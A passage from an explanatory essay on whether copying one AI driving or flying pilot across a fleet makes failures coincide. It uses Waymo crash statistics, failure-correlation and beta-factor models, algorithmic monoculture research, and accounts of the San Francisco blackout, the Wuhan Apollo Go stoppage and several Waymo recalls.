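Waymo has studied how its models improve as they grow. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of a single design family on about 500,000 hours of driving. The models had to predict what other road users would do and plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training, which has the general form

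error = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants found by experiment. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining error. For illustration, if that fraction were a fifth, an error of 100 would fall to 80, then 64, then 51. The error keeps falling, but each step takes ten times as much computing as the last and reduces the error by less.

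Engineers can use more computing without more experience by training a bigger model on the same records. Waymo's summary of the work, *scaling laws in autonomous driving* (2025), adds that more data is also "critical" to better performance. It reports a similar trend in closed-loop tests, in which the model's choices affect what happens next. These tests matter because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly once its small errors add up.

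This supports the idea that a driving model can use very large amounts of data, which is one part of the argument for fleet learning. It doesn't show that the data has to come from a fleet. One car could in principle record 500,000 hours, though it would have to drive day and night for 57 years. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars, which could together record that much if each drove for 125 hours. A fleet also encounters more places and more rare events than one car does. Outsiders can't easily check Waymo's results because they come from its own models and data.

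### A safe driver or a learning fleet?

Waymo's crash record is the most widely quoted evidence about a shared pilot in public use. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower.

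The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human rate is exactly known and chance is the only source of error, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and the corresponding interval is about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't yet report a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for one.

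However, the crash rate for human drivers isn't known exactly. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, which also affects crash rates.

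The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The researchers counted only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and they had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

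The advantage varied by city. IIHS puts it at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, though on a small sample. Some of this variation may come from differences in the human drivers or the districts compared. Still, a pilot that does very well in one city may not do equally well in another.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that totals like Waymo's can serve as publicity and play down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. This criticism is fair where shared failure is concerned, because a hundred cars that block a junction together may injure nobody, and the injury rate would then not include the event.

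Other critics quoted there argue that Waymo's figures mainly prove the value of automatic emergency braking, because Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The crash types make this doubtful. Emergency braking mostly prevents cars from running into the one in front, but Waymo reports that its largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes when 404 were expected. Front-to-rear crashes fell by 48%. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. Injury claims were still 90% lower for Waymo's cars. This study addresses the age of the cars but not the distracted drivers, who belong in the comparison because they are part of ordinary human driving.

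All this is good evidence that the cars drive more safely than people do on the roads where they operate, but it is poor evidence of fleet learning, because the totals combine every software and hardware version that has carried passengers without a driver. A fleet whose pilot started out excellent and never improved could have produced the same totals. Waymo explains that separating the versions would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions.

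A rough comparison of two editions of Waymo's figures shows almost no improvement relative to human drivers. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles and had about 156 injury crashes, or 0.71 per million miles. The June totals imply about 27 more in the next 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. That rate is a quarter lower, but human drivers would also have had fewer crashes on the new miles, about 3.2 per million instead of 3.9, probably because the cars were driving in a different mix of places. Waymo's cars had 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the new miles, compared with 82% fewer before.

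Even that comparison is weak. It assumes that Waymo hasn't revised its earlier counts, and with only 27 crashes, the true reduction on the new miles could be anywhere from about 76% to 89%. An improvement of a few percentage points would be too small to detect. Any improvement that did show up might come from better sensors or maps rather than the fleet's experience. Waymo could test whether that experience helps by training one version of its driver with the latest fleet data and one without, then running both through the same simulated situations.

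### Learning in combat aircraft

Combat aircraft gather experience slowly. The X-62A's eight test flights in April 2026 yielded 27 intercepts, while the 96 robots completed 24 attempts a minute. Agents that fly fighters must therefore practise mostly in simulators, where thousands of copies can fight at once and crashes do no physical damage.

Engineers can still use real flights to correct errors in the simulator. An agent may learn a turn that works only because the simulated air is too smooth or the simulated sensor too precise. When the real aircraft behaves differently, engineers can adjust the simulator, retrain the agent and fly again. This process resembles fleet learning, but it needs only one aircraft, such as the X-62A, and every later copy of the agent benefits mainly from the better simulator.

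The Air Force now has more than one aircraft for this purpose. The F-16 that began flying under AI control in 2026 is one of a group converted under the VENOM programme. DARPA says the conversion kit automates the jet's controls and sensors without changing its core software. Several converted aircraft can fly more often than the single X-62A, and differences between them could show whether an agent has merely adapted to one airframe, as the policies trained on a single robot seem to have done.

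The VENOM aircraft will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which plans to test multiple AI agents in live flight. Among other things, the programme aims to develop models faster and make them better at predicting real results, which would strengthen the feedback loop between simulator and flight. DARPA also expects the work to help the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Its announcement includes no measurement of fleet learning, such as an agent's results before and after training on data from other aircraft. Until the programme publishes such a measurement, the claim that combat aircraft will learn as a fleet rests on analogy with packing robots and on simulator results.

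The analogy is weakest where an enemy is involved. A phone box keeps the same shape after robots learn to close it, so last week's successes remain good examples. In air combat, the stored successes may be moves that the other side has since learned to expect. The system would also need a record of which attempts succeeded, and after a fight beyond visual range nobody may be sure whether the missile hit or the enemy turned for home.

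## How does copying change the chance of many failures at once?

Even a pilot that has learned from a whole fleet will sometimes fail. Copying it to more vehicles doesn't change the average number of failures per vehicle, but it can change when they happen. A fleet might go months with few or no failures, then have a hundred vehicles fail on the same day.

### The same average with a wider spread

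Suppose a fleet has N vehicles, and each has a chance p of failing on a given day. A failure could be a crash, or a stop in the road that needs a person's help. The expected number of failures that day is N × p, whether the vehicles fail independently or all together, because expected numbers add up even when the events are related.

The spread around that average does depend on how they are related. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. It is 0 if the vehicles fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. Each vehicle contributes p(1−p) to the variance, and each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs adds 2rp(1−p), so the total is

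variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, the expected number of failures is one a day, whatever the correlation r between any two vehicles' failures. If r = 0, the standard deviation is about 1, and five or more failures occur on fewer than one day in 250. If r = 0.1, the variance is about 101 and the standard deviation about 10. Even this small correlation has a large effect because it applies to all 499,500 pairs of vehicles.

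In one fleet with r close to 0.1, 100 vehicles fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. In another with similar r, the whole fleet fails on one day in 10,000, and an average of about 0.9 vehicles fail separately on each of the other days. Both fleets average one failure a day with a standard deviation of about 10. The formula gives about the same result for both, though a company would prepare very differently for 100 stranded cars every few months than for 1,000 once in 27 years.

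A bigger fleet doesn't average out correlated failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures falls from 0.1% of a fleet of 1,000 vehicles to 0.01% of a fleet of 100,000. If they are correlated with r = 0.1, it is about 1% at either size. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a more general result for fleets of AI agents in finance that share one underlying model. As the fleet grows, the agents' separate risks average out, but the risk from a common shock, such as a bad model update, does not.

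### When copies fail together

The correlation between failures, r, can be below 1 even when cars run identical software, because cars on different streets receive different inputs. Vehicles with a shared flaw fail at the same time only if they encounter its trigger at the same time.

Suppose every car in the fleet misreads a ladder lying in the road, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of meeting one on a given day. Ladders fall in separate incidents, so r, the correlation between two cars' failures, is close to 0 even though every car has the flaw. Suppose instead that the cars freeze when traffic lights go dark, and a power cut darkens the whole city on one day in 1,000. Each car's chance of failing is the same, but r = 1 because either every car freezes or none does. If power cuts come on one day in 100 and each affects a tenth of the fleet, r is about 0.1.

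The correlation therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the software, so engineers can't work it out by examining the pilot alone. The same release could have a low r in a town with a reliable power supply and a high r in a city with an old grid.

The value of r also depends on the period over which failures are counted. Suppose one software release in ten has a flaw that gives each car a 1% chance of failing over the following month, and the other releases have no flaw. The expected number of failures is again one, now per month, but a flawed release causes about ten. Over the month, r is about 0.009 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, even if no two cars fail on the same day.

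Those ten failures would happen about three days apart, so engineers could prevent most of the remaining seven by withdrawing the release after the third. If a common trigger stopped the same ten cars within a minute, the monthly count would be the same, but nobody could withdraw the release in time. To know how exposed it is, a company therefore needs the time and place of each failure as well as the total.

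### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long dealt with common-cause failures, which can disable a plant's spare pumps and generators along with the ones in use. The beta-factor model divides a component's chance of failure, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Some of a component's failures affect only that component. The remaining fraction, β, comes from common causes, each of which disables every component in the group.

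Suppose a plant has two pumps and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If a tenth of failures come from a common cause (β = 0.1), both fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third pump would hardly help, since a common cause would disable it as well. If an operator finds one pump broken, the chance that the other is broken too is about 10%, rather than 0.1%.

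When failures are rare, β nearly equals the r in the variance formula. The fleet that fails completely on one day in 10,000 fits the beta-factor model with β = 0.1.

Real common causes often disable only part of a group, but the beta-factor model ignores this. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that plant operators have mostly replaced the model with more detailed ones. The handbook still recommends it where information about common causes is scarce or a simple approach will do. The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors, where αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k components failed. Analysts can calculate these factors directly from records of past events.

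Suppose a robotaxi company records 100 failure events. Ninety-five stopped one car each, four stopped ten cars each, and one stopped 200 cars, so α₁ = 0.95, α₁₀ = 0.04 and α₂₀₀ = 0.01. Although most events stopped only one car, a single event accounts for 200 of the 335 cars stopped. The estimate of α₂₀₀ is based on that one event, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The NRC can draw on analyses of more than 900 events and conditions at nuclear plants since 1969, but a young robotaxi company has no comparable record of large stoppages.

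Common causes also weaken the backups inside a single vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes faults, where something breaks, from "performance insufficiencies", where a working part isn't good enough for the conditions. Engineers can often stop a fault in one part from affecting another. Using different types of sensors makes them less likely to fall short together, but doesn't rule it out. Thick fog, for instance, can hamper both a camera and a lidar. If a car's backup fails in fog for this reason, so will the backup in every other car of the same design that drives through that fog.

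### When the better shared pilot is still the right choice

A wider spread matters only if many failures at once do more harm than the same number of separate failures. If they don't, the company should simply choose the pilot with the lowest p. To allow for the extra harm, suppose that x failures on one day cost

x + kx²

The constant k sets how fast the harm grows when failures coincide. Since the average of x² equals the variance plus the square of the mean, the average daily cost is

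mean + k(variance + mean²)

The shared pilot from the first example (p = 0.001, r = 0.1) costs 1 + 101.8k a day on average. A fleet of independent pilots that are each twice as likely to fail (p = 0.002, r = 0) costs about 2 + 6k. The shared pilot costs less as long as k is below about 0.010.

At that value of k, 100 failures on one day do about 200 units of harm, while 100 failures on separate days do about 101. A shared pilot that fails half as often is therefore the right choice unless 100 failures on one day do more than about twice the harm of 100 on separate days.

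The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how it changes when the shared pilot has p = 0.001 and the independent pilots have r = 0.

| Shared pilot's r | Independent pilots' p | Break-even k | Harm of 100 failures together, compared with 100 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.167 | 15 times |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 1.1 times |
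| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 1.1 times |

In the last row, the independent pilots are only 10% more likely to fail than the shared pilot, so the shared pilot loses its advantage if simultaneous failures do even slightly more harm than separate ones. A buyer therefore needs to know how much better the shared pilot is, and noisy tests usually overstate the top scorer's lead.

However, the comparison is too favorable to the independent pilots, because a power cut or a jammed signal can stop vehicles whatever software they run. If the independent pilots' failures had a correlation of only 0.05, the shared pilot would be better for every value of k, because the independent pilots would fail twice as often and their number of failures would vary just as much. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves that when agents' responsiveness varies with their environment,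 a fleet can face a common risk that doesn't average out, even if every agent runs a different model.

### Which losses grow faster than their number

Cars wait longer for help when many stop at once. Suppose one remote operator can free a stopped car in a minute. If 100 cars stop at the same moment, the first waits one minute, the second two, and so on, for a total of 5,050 minutes. If they stop at 100 separate times, they wait 100 minutes in total. In the fleet where 100 cars stop together on one day in 100, waiting averages about 50 minutes a day. With independent pilots that stop two cars a day at separate times, it is two minutes a day.

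With 50 operators, the 100 cars would wait only 150 minutes in total, or 1.5 minutes a day on average, and the shared pilot would again be the better choice. The company can therefore reduce k by employing more operators, though most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

Stopped cars can also block other cars. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* shows that failures in a fleet of software agents stay limited if each causes fewer than one further failure on average, and can spread through much of the fleet if each causes more than one. If each stopped car blocks 0.5 others on average, one initial stop leads to an average of two stopped cars in total. If each blocks 0.9 others, the average total is ten. Each stopped car probably blocks more cars as the streets fill up, so a hundred simultaneous stops may start a cascade that one stop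 would not.

The harm from some military losses jumps at a threshold. If a mission needs 15 drones and the commander sends 20, losing five still leaves enough to complete the mission, but losing six makes it fail. If six different missions each lose one drone, they might all still succeed.

Most of the harm from crashes grows only in proportion to the number of failures. A broken leg is just as painful whether or not someone else breaks one too, unless there are so many casualties that hospitals can't cope. For injuries, a lower p is therefore usually worth more than a lower r. Some effects even grow more slowly than the number of failures. Engineers need to diagnose a shared flaw only once, and a second car stuck in a blocked tunnel may add little to the delay.

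### A shared algorithm can do worse without any shock

The losses described so far occur on bad days, but a shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions on ordinary days, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can happen when two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

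An invented example shows how the effect arises. Ann is worth 10 to either firm, Bea 6 and Cal 0, so the correct ranking is Ann, Bea, Cal. Each firm's recruiters overlook Ann's strengths 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's, and rank the candidates Bea, Cal, Ann. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 5% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire Ann and Bea 95% of the time, for a total value of 16, and Bea and Cal the other 5% of the time, for a total of 6. The average is 15.5. If both firms use their own recruiters, they miss Ann only when both sets of recruiters overlook her, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The average is then 15.6, slightly higher than with the algorithm, although the recruiters make four times as many mistakes.

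Neither firm does better by going back to recruiters on its own. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets 7.75 on average by using it too and 7.65 by using recruiters. If its rival uses recruiters, a firm still does better with the algorithm. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and together they hire worse people than before.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. In another, the Plackett–Luce model, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking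 or use separate ones that are equally accurate. With 15 candidates and one type of random error, Kleinberg and Raghavan even found that the firm hiring second did better by using its rival's ranking.

The calculated losses were small. In one example, total quality was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The losses also disappear if the algorithm is good enough. In the example with Ann, sharing an algorithm is better than using two sets of recruiters if the algorithm overlooks her less than 4% of the time. If it overlooks her more than about 6.7% of the time, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own recruiters.

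### The case for monoculture in hiring

Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections, mainly in hiring. One is that a candidate who scores poorly on the shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones, and that a runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. Another objection concerns people's control over their own prospects. A single algorithm may give rejected applicants fewer ways to improve their chances, or make it too rewarding to game the test. Hedden and Raghavan find that these considerations count both for and against a shared algorithm.

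Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection, about information, more seriously. Several independent algorithms provide more information than one, and each may identify a good candidate whom the others miss. They grant that this favours variety, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the algorithms it replaces. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms led to better hires than one shared algorithm of the same accuracy. An ensemble, which is a shared algorithm that averages all the separate estimates, did better still, but they doubt that firms could always build one in practice.

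Variety also helps a group find good options that look bad at first. In another of their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one with the better record so far. An unlucky start could make everyone stop choosing the better option permanently if they all shared one record. The better option was identified more often by combining results from several groups that kept separate records.

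Letting firms choose their own ranking methods also limits the damage. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that the total value of the firms' hires is then never less than half of the best achievable, and is usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose "a grave risk" to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

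### What carries over to vehicles

The answer about closed doors doesn't apply to fleets. A hiring market fills a fixed number of jobs, so a job that one candidate loses goes to another. The number of cars that stop in a blackout isn't fixed and can range from none to all of them. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a similar limit for film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

The freedom to choose a different system also offers little protection. A firm that suspects a shared hiring algorithm is missing good people can profit by looking for them itself. But in a fleet, one company chooses the pilot for every car, and it may not be the one harmed when its cars block an ambulance. Competition between companies could still help if a city or an air force can easily switch to a rival's pilot.

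Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is most relevant where one vehicle can find what another misses, as when two drones search the same area for a target. Suppose independently developed pilots each miss the target 20% of the time, while a better shared pilot misses it 5% of the time. If the independently developed pilots' errors are statistically independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If the shared pilot always made the same mistake in both drones, they would both miss it 5% of the time, so the drones would find the target more often with the less accurate pilots.

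But two drones see the target from different angles and at different moments, which two firms reading the same ranking do not. If the shared pilot's misses have a correlation of r, the chance that both drones miss is

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

This is below 4% when r is less than about 0.79. So the better shared pilot does better in this comparison unless its two copies almost always miss together, as they might if an enemy found camouflage that works from every angle.

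The condition that the algorithms be equally good matters a great deal for vehicles, because the case for a shared pilot is that it is better than the alternatives. If several suppliers' pilots are about equally good, the argument for variety applies fully. An ensemble could combine their strengths in one pilot if each car's computer could run it fast enough. The ensemble would probably make fewer mistakes than any of its members, but every car would have a copy, so all the cars would still share its remaining mistakes.

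The argument about unlucky starts partly applies to fleets. A fleet that shares one record could abandon a good manoeuvre after a few bad results. But unlike the people in the simulation, a fleet's engineers can have the pilot retry the manoeuvre in a simulator, where a bad result harms nobody.

As the first section noted, pilots trained separately on the same records may share a flaw. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how often several models trained on one dataset will all be wrong about the same case. Some mistakes come from random choices made during training, and training again with different random choices can correct them. It can't do much about a kind of case that is missing from the data. If such cases make up a fraction s of everything the models might meet, the chance that n randomly chosen records include none of them is

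(1 − s)ⁿ

If a situation such as a flooded underpass appears in one record in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 records has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. With 50,000 records, the chance is 0.7%. If a company trained two pilots on the same 10,000 records, there would still be a 37% chance that neither had seen the situation. Driving companies select unusual records instead of sampling at random, but they can only select from what their cars have already encountered.

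## What happened when robotaxi fleets failed together?

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets, much like the cars in the previous section's imagined blackout. A little over three months later, at least 100 of another company's robotaxis stopped in a single evening in Wuhan, in central China, apparently without a power cut. Since December 2025, Waymo has filed five recalls, each covering most or all of its fleet, for mistakes that its cars made one at a time or in small groups.

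### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had 800 to 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The company says it designs them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. That night, Fortune reported, some cars put on their hazard lights and stopped without crossing the junction. Others stopped in the middle of it, and human drivers had to swerve round them. One resident of the Mission District saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

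Most of the cars got out of the way, and Waymo said they completed most active trips before returning to depots or pulling over. But people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were "becoming a default roadside assistance".

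Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who has criticised Waymo's use of mileage totals, thought the problem was that the company couldn't handle so many requests for remote help at once, not that the cars' software had failed. He called this an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

A hypothetical example shows why suspending service early would have helped. Suppose 300 cars are driving during a power cut. Each reaches a dead traffic light every three minutes and asks for help at one light in five, so it makes a request after every 15 minutes of driving. An operator takes a minute to handle each request, so five operators can release five cars a minute. Since 75 moving cars produce five requests a minute, the number of stopped cars will grow until only 75 are moving and 225 are standing in the road.

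With 20 operators and evenly spaced requests, only about 19 cars would be stopped at any moment. The company could also keep its five operators and take half the cars off the road at the start, which would leave 75 stopped instead of 225.

Koopman's explanation accounts well for how many cars got stuck, but less well for where they stopped. A car that halts in the middle of a junction is in a bad place however quickly an operator answers. Waymo has since updated its cars' software, so it evidently thought the cars' own behaviour needed to change as well.

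### Why stopping is safe for one car and not for a hundred

When a single robotaxi stops because its software can't find a safe way forward, the risk is usually small, because a stationary car can't run anyone over and other drivers can go round it. An operator can look through the car's cameras and suggest a route, and if that fails, a recovery truck can collect it.

Each of these safeguards depends on most of the other cars still moving. If a hundred robotaxis stop, some will block the lanes that drivers would have used to get round the others. The operators will have a queue of cars to deal with, and the recovery truck will be stuck in traffic. Ambulances will be stuck too, and they may have more calls than usual, because whatever stopped the cars may also have hurt people.

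San Francisco had some warning of this. Before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, the city's transport and fire officials reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. After the power cut, Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might block the roads. An earthquake could also damage the phone network that connects the cars to their operators, so a company might be unable to clear the streets even with plenty of staff.

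### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited by The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

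The officer said the doors could open, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police for help. Local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars. Gioino adds that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, where there may be nowhere to walk. Police reported no injuries.

Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean a crashed server, a lost data connection, a bad software release or something else. They were still investigating at the time, and Baidu didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters. Neither the police nor Baidu seems to have published a fuller explanation since.

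If a hundred cars really did stop at nearly the same moment, with nothing unusual on the roads, the cause was more likely something they were all connected to than a flaw in the learned driver. Such a flaw would normally show up in different cars at different times, unless something like a blackout exposed it everywhere. This is only an inference from the timing, and the stops may have been more spread out than the headlines suggest.

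Whatever the original failure was, the Apollo Go cars made it worse by stopping in traffic. A car that loses contact with its servers could in principle use its onboard software to leave an elevated road before stopping. If the cars were following a shared emergency rule when they stopped, that rule needs fixing whether or not Baidu finds a fault in its servers.

Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that a few weeks after Baidu's failure China suspended all new permits for autonomous driving, so companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. There seems to be no public notice from the Chinese government, so the exact terms are uncertain. If the report is right, Baidu's failure also halted the growth of competitors such as Pony.ai and WeRide, which operate their own fleets.

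### School buses

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that its vehicles have a safety defect. The owner of an ordinary car usually has to take it to a dealer for repair, but Waymo owns the robotaxis it recalls and can update their software remotely, so they often stay in service. Its earlier recalls dealt with errors in predicting how a towed vehicle would move and in responding to poles, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

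In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses. US drivers generally must wait while a bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing. The cars slowed or stopped correctly but then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software already had features to keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding up the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

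Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a newer version gets wrong a case that an older version handled correctly. The features for making way became hazardous only when a different part of the software changed. It was a failure of the whole driver, and every car that received the release had the flaw. It may not have been only a failure of learning, because Waymo's learned model handles prediction, among other jobs, but the features may be rules that engineers wrote by hand. It's unclear from the filing whether they are.

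The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. In October, engineers studied a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal schedule, and did so in stages between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, but there were no collisions.

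### Violations after the fix

A year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the hotfix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating the school-bus violations. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026.

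Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, stresses that the review is not a finding and that the total number of incidents isn't public. Without that number, "most" is hard to interpret. The cars had the August release for about nine weeks before Waymo finished sending out the hotfix. If the violations stopped at the end of March 2026, the period after the fix was about 19 weeks, and most of the violations could have happened in it even if the weekly rate had dropped by up to about half. If they continued until the review opened in November, that period was about 50 weeks, and the rate could have dropped by as much as 82%.

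Waymo's fleet was also growing, and more people were probably watching for violations after the first reports, so the hotfix may have helped a good deal. But it did not remove the problem, because the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said its fix was in place, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

Some of the later violations may have had a different cause. HeadTopics reports that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on because a remote operator had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Changing the driving software alone could not have corrected the operator's mistake, but a stricter operating rule might have kept the car waiting until the bus's lights went off. NHTSA has said it will look for the causes of the later incidents. Until it reports, nobody outside Waymo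 can tell how many were caused by the original flaw, by remote staff or by something else.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), 3,791 vehicles had the same defect. Better sensors might not have helped, because the software could detect the flood but responded to it wrongly.

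Waymo changed its operating rules for the whole fleet that same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. No fleet of human drivers could have changed its habits so quickly. The new rules made the cars less likely to encounter a flood, but did not make them better at handling one.

The warning could have come earlier, since another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today. The limits also seem to have had gaps. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. NHTSA meanwhile wrote to Waymo that the company still had to describe the permanent remedy it was developing.

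The filing lists the affected system's production dates as March 2022 to April 2026. If the defect was present throughout, it went unnoticed, or at least uncorrected, for about four years. A shared flaw can stay hidden for a long time if the fleet rarely encounters the conditions that expose it, then appear when the company expands to a place with different weather.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

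One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his Waymo sped up as it entered a construction zone with police in the distance. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade remembered telling his fiancée that they were going to die in the car.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the errors may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. If the second explanation is right, the software let a normally sensible action override a more important rule, as it did when making way for a bus.

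Of the 13 incidents listed, one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If the cars had made mistakes independently, it is very unlikely that 12 of the 13 would have fallen on just two days. A road closure lasts for hours, so one car after another can reach it, and copies of the same driver are likely to make the same mistake there.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again on 19 May. It began sending out new software on 16 June, and all the cars had it by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone, and improved the information it gives cars about planned closures. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

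### The California ban and the November recalls

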